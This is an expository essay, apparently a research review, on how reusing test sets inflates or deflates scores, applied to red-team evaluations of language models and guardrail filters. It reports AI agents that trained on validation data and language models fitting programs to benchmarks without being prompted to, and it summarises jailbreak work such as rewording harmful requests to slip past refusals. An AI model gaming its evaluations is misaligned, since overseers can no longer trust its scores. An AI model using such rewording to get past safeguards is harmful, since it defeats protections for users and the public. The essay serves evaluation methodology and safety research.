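Blum and Hardt designed a way to restrict feedback on leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best result so far. Their mechanism, the Ladder, compares each submission with the previous best. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it in rounded form. If not, it repeats the old best score, so the contestant learns only that there was no clear improvement.

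This defeats the random-guess attack because each record makes the next one harder to set, so the contestant has only a few lucky lists to combine. In general, a score between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin η at most about 1/η times, so a short description can record which submissions improved and by how much. Blum and Hardt apply the bit-counting argument to that description. Contestants can submit as often as they like, and the resulting error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions.

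Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further, to one bit indicating whether a submission beat the previous best. They tested this with AI agents doing machine-learning research on eight datasets. The agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, the proven bounds on the gap between reused and held-out scores were between about 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The actual gaps were at most 1.9 points.

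Those datasets had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. With 500 red-team cases, the general formula for 50 submissions and 7 improvements gives a margin of about 15 points, compared with over 55 if the team sees every exact score. Learning only whether an attack improved may also be a bigger handicap for red-teamers than for these agents, which had unlimited access to the training data.

Bertran and colleagues also gave agents full access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Sometimes the agents had trained on the validation examples. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a language model searching for better programs as the adaptive analyst, and reports that leading models fitted their programs to the benchmark even without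 a prompt to behave adversarially.

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters for red teaming because several red teams that test on the same cases and share what they learn are like one contestant with several accounts.

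Reporting several scores is another problem. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards that rank models on many criteria, as a red-team report does when it lists success rates by category of harm. A submission that isn't the best overall may still be the best under some weighting of the categories, so the leaderboard publishes new information much more often. In the worst case, the Ladder's advantage vanishes even when the number of criteria grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

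Allouah and Duchi demonstrated this on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their attack generates thousands of random rules for choosing which of two existing models answers each prompt, then combines the rules that scored well. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the final combination ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in an average of 48.5 percent of trials. That figure rose to 95.2 percent when the leaderboard also published the individual criterion scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria. The attack is artificial, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

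### The quadratic limit

Better methods of answering questions can't make a test set reusable indefinitely. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions from n samples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about n², which is also about how many questions can be answered accurately by adding noise to the answers.

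In both proofs, an analyst works out which items are in the hidden sample, then asks a question for which those items are unrepresentative. The method comes from watermarking, where a company gives each customer a slightly different copy of a film to trace pirated copies. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² questions to identify one item and repeats this for nearly all n items, for a total of about n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman use a more efficient watermarking code, which identifies all of them with about n² questions in total.

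The limit assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist and that the data has many dimensions, as text prompts do. Steinke and Ullman also prove a version that doesn't rely on one-way functions and applies even with unlimited computing power, but it requires about n² dimensions. The analyst in the proofs already knows the whole population and asks questions only to make the test fail, which developers wouldn't normally do. Reused benchmarks have often held up much better than the theory's worst case. The limit rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't predict what will happen to a particular red-team test.

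### Two loops with opposite errors

In red teaming, either the attack or the defence can change between tests on the same cases. Both loops fit the theory, but the people running them want opposite results:

| | Attacker loop | Defender loop |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A red team or attacker model revising its attack | A developer or patch-writing model revising the defence |
| Sample | The test cases | The test cases, with any attacks recorded on them |
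| Question | How often does this attack succeed? | How often do attacks succeed against this defence? |
| Answer | The ASR, often with transcripts | The ASR, often with transcripts |
| Version the analyst keeps | The one with the highest ASR | The one with the lowest ASR |
| Likely error for fresh cases | ASR too high | ASR too low |

Suppose a red team tries 20 variants of an attack on 100 cases, and each variant would succeed on 30 percent of fresh cases. If the variants' results are unrelated, the best variant will succeed on about 39 percent of the 100 cases. Similarly, if a developer tries 20 patches on 100 cases and every patch leaves the attack's true success rate at 30 percent, the best patch will appear to lower it to about 22 percent. In practice, variants tend to fail on the same hard cases, which makes both errors smaller.

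Picking the best of 20 versions uses only their scores. If a team also reads the transcripts, its measured ASR can become much less accurate. For example, the team could write a filter that blocks the exact text of every successful attack. Replaying those attacks would then give an ASR of zero, even though the rate for reworded attacks might hardly change.

An attacker can learn during a campaign without reusing its test. If it applies a lesson from case 17 to case 18, and case 18 hasn't yet influenced it, the result on case 18 fairly measures the attacker as it is at that point. The results depend on one another, but they aren't biased upward. Bias arises when the attacker returns to case 17 and evaluators count the new result as evidence about fresh cases. In OpenAI's ten-scenario test of GPT-Red, for example, a second visit to a scenario would be reuse even though training had never included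 that scenario.

JailbreakSkill's main results came from an attacker loop, since the system developed and scored its new skills on the same requests. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by dividing the 520 AdvBench requests into 286 for training the attacker, 26 for checking it during development and 208 for the test. The design also uses 172 HarmBench requests as a second test set.

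*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests a defence that recovers requests an attacker has disguised and screens them again. The main results came from the same 100 HarmBench requests that had guided the design, including the choice of attacks and where to place the decoding steps. A rerun on held-out requests, with every setting unchanged, supported the main comparisons between versions of the defence. The undefended models did slightly worse on the new requests, so the paper treats the absolute safety levels as specific to the original 100.

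The defender loop is more dangerous for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because its error makes the system look safer than it is. The attacker loop inflates the ASR, which errs on the side of caution but can still distort comparisons between models. If the attacker and the defender both adapt on the same cases, the two errors shift the ASR in opposite directions, and the final score could be too high or too low.

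Automated improvement makes both loops faster, so some recent work limits the feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling a self-improving agent only whether each change passed, and dividing the permitted chance of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. This uses the same counting argument as the Ladder. In principle, it could control the statistical error from reusing tests in either loop, as long as the agent doesn't also see the transcripts.

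### Where the comparison fails

The theory's guarantees apply to fresh cases from the same population as the old ones. A competition organizer can get such cases by splitting the data at random. A red team can split its list of harmful requests this way, but it has no random sample of future attacks. Even a large set of cases that nobody has reused therefore supports only claims about similar cases.

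The check in *Blind, Not Weak* shows how narrow that claim can be. It used new requests but disguised them with the same eleven attacks used during development. The four attackers that adapted to the defence were tested only on the original 100 requests. The check is good evidence that the design wasn't fitted to those 100 requests, but it can't show how the defence would handle a new kind of attack.

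Attackers also respond to the defence. In the leaderboard example, the hidden labels stay the same whatever the contestant submits. But when a developer blocks one attack, people who want the harmful output will look for another, so the patch changes the population of attacks. A holdout set of attacks collected before the patch can show whether the developer fitted the patch to particular examples, but not how attackers will respond to it, even with added noise or limited feedback.

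*P2Patch* (2026) provides a measured example from software repair. An automated system writes a patch for a security flaw and checks that the patch blocks the input that exposed the flaw. An attacker then looks for other inputs that exploit the same flaw in the patched program. In 41 percent of runs, the system produced a patch that passed its own check but failed to block another input, which the researchers confirmed by running it. The check was right about the input it tested but couldn't cover the inputs an attacker would look for next.

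The theory is also about averages, while many red-team findings are individual failures. If an attacker tunes itself on 100 cases until it breaks 60 of them, 60 percent may greatly overstate its success rate on fresh cases, but the developer still has 60 real failures to fix. Random guessing on the leaderboard produces nothing similarly useful, because a lucky majority vote has no value outside the labels it was fitted to.

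## What happened when reused machine-learning test sets were rebuilt

By 2019, machine-learning researchers had been using scores on the same few public test sets to adjust new models for up to 25 years. That year, three groups compared scores on reused tests with scores on fresh data. They found little overfitting, and the models' ranking barely changed even where scores fell sharply. This is encouraging for anyone who reuses a red-team suite, but most of the likely reasons for it apply less strongly to red teaming.

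### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small pictures) and ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs). They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labeling procedures as closely as they could. The new test sets contained 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet images that nobody had used to tune a model.

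Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

old score − new score = overfitting to the old test + difference between the two populations of images + sampling error in the new test

With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about 1 percentage point, which leaves overfitting and a shift in the data as possible explanations for the drop in accuracy. Results from a single model can't separate the two, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from a decade of research. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most accuracy on new images if that tuning had caused overfitting.

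The models with the highest scores on the old tests lost the least accuracy on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while an older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent. Across all the models, each additional point on the old test went with about 1.7 more points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 more on the new ImageNet test. The rankings hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated the two on the old test.

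The smaller drop for better models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test also spreads models out. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, s. Its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

where μ is the average difficulty of the images, σ is the spread of their difficulty, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the value inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. For the best CIFAR-10 model it fell from 2.14 to 1.70, and for the older method from 1.06 to 0.62. The two drops are almost identical, so harder images alone could explain both results, with no extra overfitting in the best model.

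Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. To check, they would have needed new images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

### Why the new ImageNet was harder

Small choices in building a test set can change scores a lot. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each one. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled pictures. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set built to match the original's selection rates, 3.2 points lower on the set of pictures that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the set of the most frequently selected pictures. That 14-point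 range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst neural networks they tested, excluding the oldest.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the 11.7-point drop they measured to noise in those selection rates. Recht and colleagues had shown each picture to about ten workers, so some of the many unclear pictures in the candidate pool got high selection rates by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each to find matches for coins that always land heads. A few will land heads all ten times and seem to match, but they will land heads only half the time when flipped again.

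Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers and found a selection rate of 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new images meant to match them. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 percentage points of the drop in accuracy remained unexplained. That remainder could come from overfitting or from some other difference between the images.

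Someone rebuilding a red-team suite could make the same mistake. If most candidate requests are borderline and the judge's harm ratings are noisy, new requests chosen to match the old ones' ratings will be less harmful on average. The ASR could then change even without overfitting.

### The lost MNIST digits

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, had a better source of fresh data, the lost part of the MNIST test set. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, originally had 60,000 test images, but its creators distributed only 10,000, and researchers had been reporting results on those for 25 years. The other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out how the creators had processed the digits and reconstructed the missing images from the source archive.

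| Classifier | Errors on the 10,000 public digits | Errors on the 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All seven classifiers made more errors on the lost digits than on the public ones, but only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped ranks. Overfitting probably doesn't explain all of the increase. The nearest-neighbor method labels a digit from the most similar training examples, and its main setting is how many to use, so there is little to overfit. Yet its error rate rose by about as many percentage points as LeNet-5's. The public digits may be slightly easier. They weren't quite a random sample, since 48 people wrote nearly half of them.

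Yadav and Bottou explain the stable rankings by pairing. Two classifiers tested on the same digits share the luck of an easy or hard sample, so only the digits on which they differ matter for the comparison. If classifier A alone gets a digits wrong and classifier B alone gets b wrong, A is worse when

(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ z

where z is about 1.7 for one comparison at 95 percent confidence and rises with the number of comparisons. Suppose A makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and B makes 170, with 40 digits that only A gets wrong and 10 that only B gets wrong. The conclusion that A is worse would hold up as one of 4,545 comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin on A's error rate of 2 percent has already grown to half a point, which is too wide to distinguish it from B's 1.7 percent. These figures assume that researchers planned all the experiments in advance, so adaptive tuning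 would require more caution in both cases.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the contest but learn their private scores only at the end. With a random split, both parts come from the same population, so a gap between the two scores must be due to overfitting or chance rather than a shift in the data.

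*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together almost point for point. The organizers of the remaining contest hadn't split the data randomly. In the four largest contests, one of which drew 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores of the top tenth of entries differed by about 1 point at most, and not always in the direction overfitting would produce.

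A more sensitive test did find signs of overfitting. Gaps too large to be likely by chance were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as expected if contestants were adapting to the public scores. Roelofs and colleagues caution that the test treats each submission as if it had its own random split, and that with very large test sets it detects gaps too small to matter.

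Five of the 34 contests had average gaps of more than 2 points. One was the contest with the non-random split. Three others had small test sets, with 90 public examples in one, 209 private examples in another and 100 private examples in the third. The fifth had about 4,000 examples in total, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these contests as outliers and suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. Red-team suites usually have 100 to 500 prompts, so they are closer in size to the outliers than to the contests that showed little overfitting. A suite with hundreds of prompts built on a handful of ideas has the same weakness as the seven-person dataset.

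Deliberate tuning can still lower a contestant's rank. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. *MLE-bench* (2024), which compares AI agents with Kaggle contestants, uses private scores because some submissions overfit the public ones.

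Later evidence from text benchmarks is less clear. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports a check on a search-engine benchmark with 5,793 public queries. On a private set scored with the same kind of labels, the top public entry would be expected to rank third or fourth. But the private set had only 45 queries, so this could easily be noise. Roelofs and colleagues ignored rank changes for a similar reason. When many entries have nearly equal scores, tiny random differences can reorder them.

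Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, draws the broader lesson in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that model rankings replicate surprisingly well but absolute scores don't. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems found that ImageNet's ranking of models even carried over to ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet.

### Do the explanations hold in red teaming?

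One explanation is that the models people test are very similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been unrelated. When the test images happen to favor one model, they usually favor the others too, so choosing the best one gains less from luck. By the standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to measure about 257,000 models to within 1 percentage point, if researchers choose all the models in advance. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold, and a stronger assumption about images that are easy for all the models raises it to 100 million.

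Successive patches to one defence are probably similar in the same way, and so are small variations on one attack. In the earlier example of 20 unrelated attack variants, the best one appeared to succeed on 39 percent of cases when its true rate was 30 percent. If pairs of variants had agreed on 85 percent of cases, the best one would have appeared to succeed on about 35 percent. But a good attacker, such as JailbreakSkill, looks for variants that succeed where the old ones failed, which removes much of the protection that similarity gives against overestimating the success rate.

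Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, offer another explanation. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when there are two classes but very little when there are 1,000, and a random guess among 1,000 is rarely right. They prove that, over the most relevant range, overfitting by a given amount takes at least about m/2 times as many queries with m classes as with two. Their best attack on ImageNet, which used a good model to narrow down the likely labels, gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries.

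This protection mostly disappears in red teaming. A filter has only two classes to choose from for each recorded attack, allow or block. An attacker has countless prompts to choose from, so it could learn little from an overall ASR alone about which prompt works on which case. But red teams normally see the result of every case and can keep whatever worked. Feldman and colleagues assume the analyst sees only the overall score. An ImageNet analyst who saw the result for every image could find all 50,000 labels by trying each of the 1,000 classes in turn.

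Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider how much analysts remember. They describe an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with each new result. Suppose two analysts with different histories see the same result. If their states always move closer together by at least a factor λ, where λ is less than 1, old results gradually lose their influence. The possible error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as it does when the analyst writes down all the questions in advance. The bound also contains the factor

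√(log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ))

which is about 4.7 when λ is 0.9 and about 21 when λ is 0.99. At a λ of 1, the analyst can remember everything and the protection is gone. Zrnic and Hardt prove a related result for analysts who anchor on early results and give later ones less and less weight.

A persistent attacker with a written library can keep a lesson unchanged from its first case to its last, so it can behave like an analyst with a λ of 1. A bandit's running averages move less with each new result, which is a little like anchoring, but the influence of new results must shrink much faster to fit the special case that Zrnic and Hardt highlight. A reset attacker forgets its lessons between cases, but the people who redesign it between campaigns still remember them. Forgetting therefore can't be relied on to keep a persistent attacker from overfitting badly, though such an attacker won't necessarily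 do so.

The most important difference may be how easily someone can raise a test score without making real progress. Recht and colleagues point out that ImageNet researchers train their models by similar methods on a fixed training set, which limits the models they can submit. It is hard to correct such a model's answer on one test image without changing its answers on many others. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that Kaggle contestants found it easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. For a developer with a list of successful attacks, overfitting is often easier. The developer can write a rule in minutes that blocks one recorded prompt and improves the score, while making the model resist attacks in general may require retraining it.

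Adding new attacks after each repair doesn't necessarily solve this. Hardt's group studied benchmarks built by alternately fitting a model and collecting examples it gets wrong, and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds.

### Ranking systems by their ASR

A red-team suite is therefore likely to be better at ranking systems than at measuring how often each one fails. On the new CIFAR-10 images, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while the older method's nearly doubled, from 14.4 to 26.9 percent. The best model was still clearly ahead, but 1.6 percent was a poor estimate of its error rate on new images. Very low attack success rates can also multiply after a small change in the test cases.

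Pairing helps on small suites too, because the size of the test cancels out of the comparison. Suppose two defences face the same fixed attacks on 500 independent cases. The first fails on 100 cases, including 40 that the second passes, and the second fails on 70, including 10 that the first passes. The conclusion that the second defence is better would again hold up as one of 4,545 planned comparisons. After 50 measurements, though, the first defence's failure rate of 20 percent would be known only to within about 6 points.

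When the attacker learns during the test, comparing two systems on the same cases controls for how hard the cases are, but not for whether the attacker happens to find a successful strategy. The attacker in the two-state model finds its strategy in 30 percent of campaigns. If it runs one campaign against each of two identical systems, it has a 42 percent chance of finding the strategy against only one of them, and that system would then appear to fail 16 times as often as the other. A ranking based on single campaigns can therefore be badly wrong even without any overfitting.

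A fair comparison also requires that the systems have had similar exposure to the attacker. ImageNet models could be compared on fairly equal terms because all their developers could tune on the same public images. GPT-5.6, unlike the earlier models, was trained against GPT-Red, so its lead could shrink or disappear against an attacker new to all of them.

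## How far language-model benchmarks have been overfitted

Replications of image-classification tests found little overfitting, but those classifiers learned from a fixed set of training images. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which may include the tests themselves. *BAITBENCH* makes a useful distinction here. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that take shortcuts on machine-learning tasks, separates test data that leaks into training from repeated querying of the same test. For a comparison with red teaming, it helps to split the causes of an inflated score further:

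| Cause of an inflated score | Counterpart in red teaming | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Published attack prompts in the training data of a model or filter | Suggestive |
| Training aimed at the test's format | Refusals trained to one style of harmful prompt | Refusals do depend on style, but it is less certain why |
| Choosing the best of many private submissions | Reporting the best of several patched versions | Only plausible |
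| Repeated development against the same items | Repeated patching against the same attacks | Documented, but the size of the error varies |

Only the last two are strictly adaptive reuse, because in them the developer uses test scores to decide what to keep. The first two can inflate a score the first time anyone runs the test, so limiting feedback as the Ladder does would not protect against them.

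### Test items in the training data

GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems, was a standard test of mathematical reasoning in 2024. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new version called GSM1k. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models, and the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

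Zhang and colleagues checked whether GSM1k was harder than GSM8K, which matters because the new ImageNet had turned out harder than the old one. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Other testers solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. Two language models too old to have seen GSM8K scored about the same on both.

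Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems in GSM1k, far more than the sampling error of 1 to 1.5 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

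Memorization explains only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test text, as a sign of whether it had seen the problems. Models that found the text more probable tended to lose more accuracy, but the relationship was loose. One of the most overfitted models gave the test a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chosen their final version by its benchmark score.

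Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly. Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in a position paper that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it without the training data.

The closest thing safety testing has to GSM1k is Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten guardrail models (filters that classify prompts as safe or harmful) on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

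The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which are easy for most filters to classify. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that passed 98 percent of harmless prompts and caught only 4.5 percent of harmful ones, roughly like the weakest in the study, would score about 40 percent on the public set and 11 percent on the new one, even if it handled old and new attacks equally badly. The different mix of prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Even if it passed every harmless public prompt, it must have caught at least 85 percent of the harmful public ones, and it caught at most 36 percent of the harmful new ones.

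The gap of about 49 points could come from contamination or from the style of the new prompts. Young wrote them to cover kinds of attack that the public sets lacked, so they may be harder. GSM1k could separate these explanations because its problems were nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. One widely used detector had a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, on a test that overlapped with public data. Its F1 score was zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a newer public benchmark. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorization. But half of those prompts are plain harmful requests, which a detector built to spot attack techniques might miss even if it hadn't memorized anything.

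It is reasonable for developers to train a model on published attacks so that it resists them, but using the same attacks to estimate how the model will handle new ones is a problem.

### Training aimed at the test's format

A model can also prepare for a test without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models, which have had only their initial training. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to that training. They fitted the formula

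A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, cₑ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

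Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a further experiment, they gave the extra training only to some older models, which then scored 9 and 22 points higher than the same models without it.

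Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether the format was responsible. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model's answer is normally the ending it assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorized questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models had most likely become better at multiple choice. The evidence for GSM8K is less clear, because 600,000 mathematics examples teach mathematics as well as the format.

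Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object to comparing models that have had different amounts of this kind of training, though they don't regard the training itself as cheating. Their solution is to give all the models the same extra training before the test. A red team can't easily do the same, because it needs to know how the released model behaves, and extra safety training would change that behavior.

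A model overfitted to a red-team benchmark has learned to refuse requests written in the style of the test. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on blunt, alarming wording that real attackers would avoid. They also found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. Under a looser definition of similarity, about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of a GSM8K sample of the same size.

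When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming wording from requests but kept the harmful aim, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent on AdvBench and from 10.55 to 79.10 percent on HarmBench. This is strong evidence that refusals depend on wording. It doesn't show that developers trained on these datasets, since any refusal training that uses bluntly worded requests could have the same effect. The higher figures also come from requests rewritten to get past refusals, so they don't estimate how often the models help ordinary malicious users.

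Kaur distinguishes "behavioral safety", in which a model refuses particular phrasings of a harmful request, from "structural safety", in which it avoids the harm however the request is phrased. A low attack success rate (ASR) on a uniform set of prompts is mainly evidence of behavioral safety. Beyer and colleagues similarly suspect that the rigid, English-only, single-message prompts in common test sets leave blind spots in safety training, which would help explain why some very simple attacks work.

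### The best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer that does this can publish the version with the highest score and withdraw the rest.

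This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a bell-shaped error with a standard error of σ. The chance that all 27 scores are less than x standard errors above the true level is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. That chance reaches one half when x is about 1.95, and the highest score is on average 2.0σ above the true level. The average excess is 0.56σ for the best of two versions, 1.54σ for the best of 10 and 2.25σ for the best of 50.

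Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the error ranges overlap, so the scores don't differ by more than chance. The standard error was about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing only the best score. With an error of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points above their average.

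The dispute over the size of the effect is largely about assumptions. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage of their paper, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is smaller than in the experiment with identical models. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can settle how much Meta gained.

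Arena's operators also defend the practice itself, arguing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it is good if testing before release helps developers find the model people prefer. They have a point when the versions really differ. If the versions' true levels have a standard deviation of τ, the highest of 27 scores will be about 2√(τ² + σ²) above the average. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that gain is real and the rest is luck. With τ and σ both at 11 points, the winner would score about 31 points above average, and half of that would disappear in a new test.

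The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues argue that only a few companies knew they could test many versions. Arena responds that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit several versions, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where some of the paper's authors work.

Collecting new votes is a good way to correct scores inflated by luck. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows testing several private versions but marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after release. If Arena combines old and new votes in equal numbers, half of the original bias remains. Using only the new votes would remove the bias immediately.

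A developer could do the same thing with patches. Suppose it tests 27 patched versions of a model on 200 independent cases, and the true attack success rate is 2 percent for every version. Each version has a 1.8 percent chance of showing no successful attacks. If the versions' results are unrelated, the chance that at least one shows none is 38 percent. The rule of three would then put that version's attack success rate below 1.5 percent, when it is actually 2 percent. Real patches tend to fail on the same cases, which would lower the 38 percent.

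The selection effect can be much larger when the attacker learns, because results vary so much between campaigns. In the two-state model, 70 percent of campaigns never find the strategy. If a developer ran three campaigns against one unchanged model and reported the lowest result, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one campaign had failed to find it. The reported ASR would then be around 5 percent or lower, compared with a true average of 27.5 percent.

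This counterpart is only plausible so far. Meta's versions came to light because they appeared in public votes, and a company's internal red-team runs leave no such public record. Researchers could make a similar choice of test cases in published work. Beyer and colleagues note that papers often use subsets of 40 to 159 prompts with little or no explanation of how they were chosen. They attribute the use of subsets to limited computing power, a preference for harder examples and attempts to remove bad prompts, so it isn't evidence that anyone picked the subset with the best result.

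### Repeated development against the same items

Developers use benchmark scores to guide their work. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data by running extensive experiments and scoring the results on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard that included GSM8K did much worse on GSM1k. But neither finding separates the effect of repeated development from other causes of overfitting, because the same developers may also have trained on test questions or close imitations of them.

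In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, because of faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Developers had been reporting scores on the benchmark since August 2024, so it would seem a likely place to find this kind of overfitting, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

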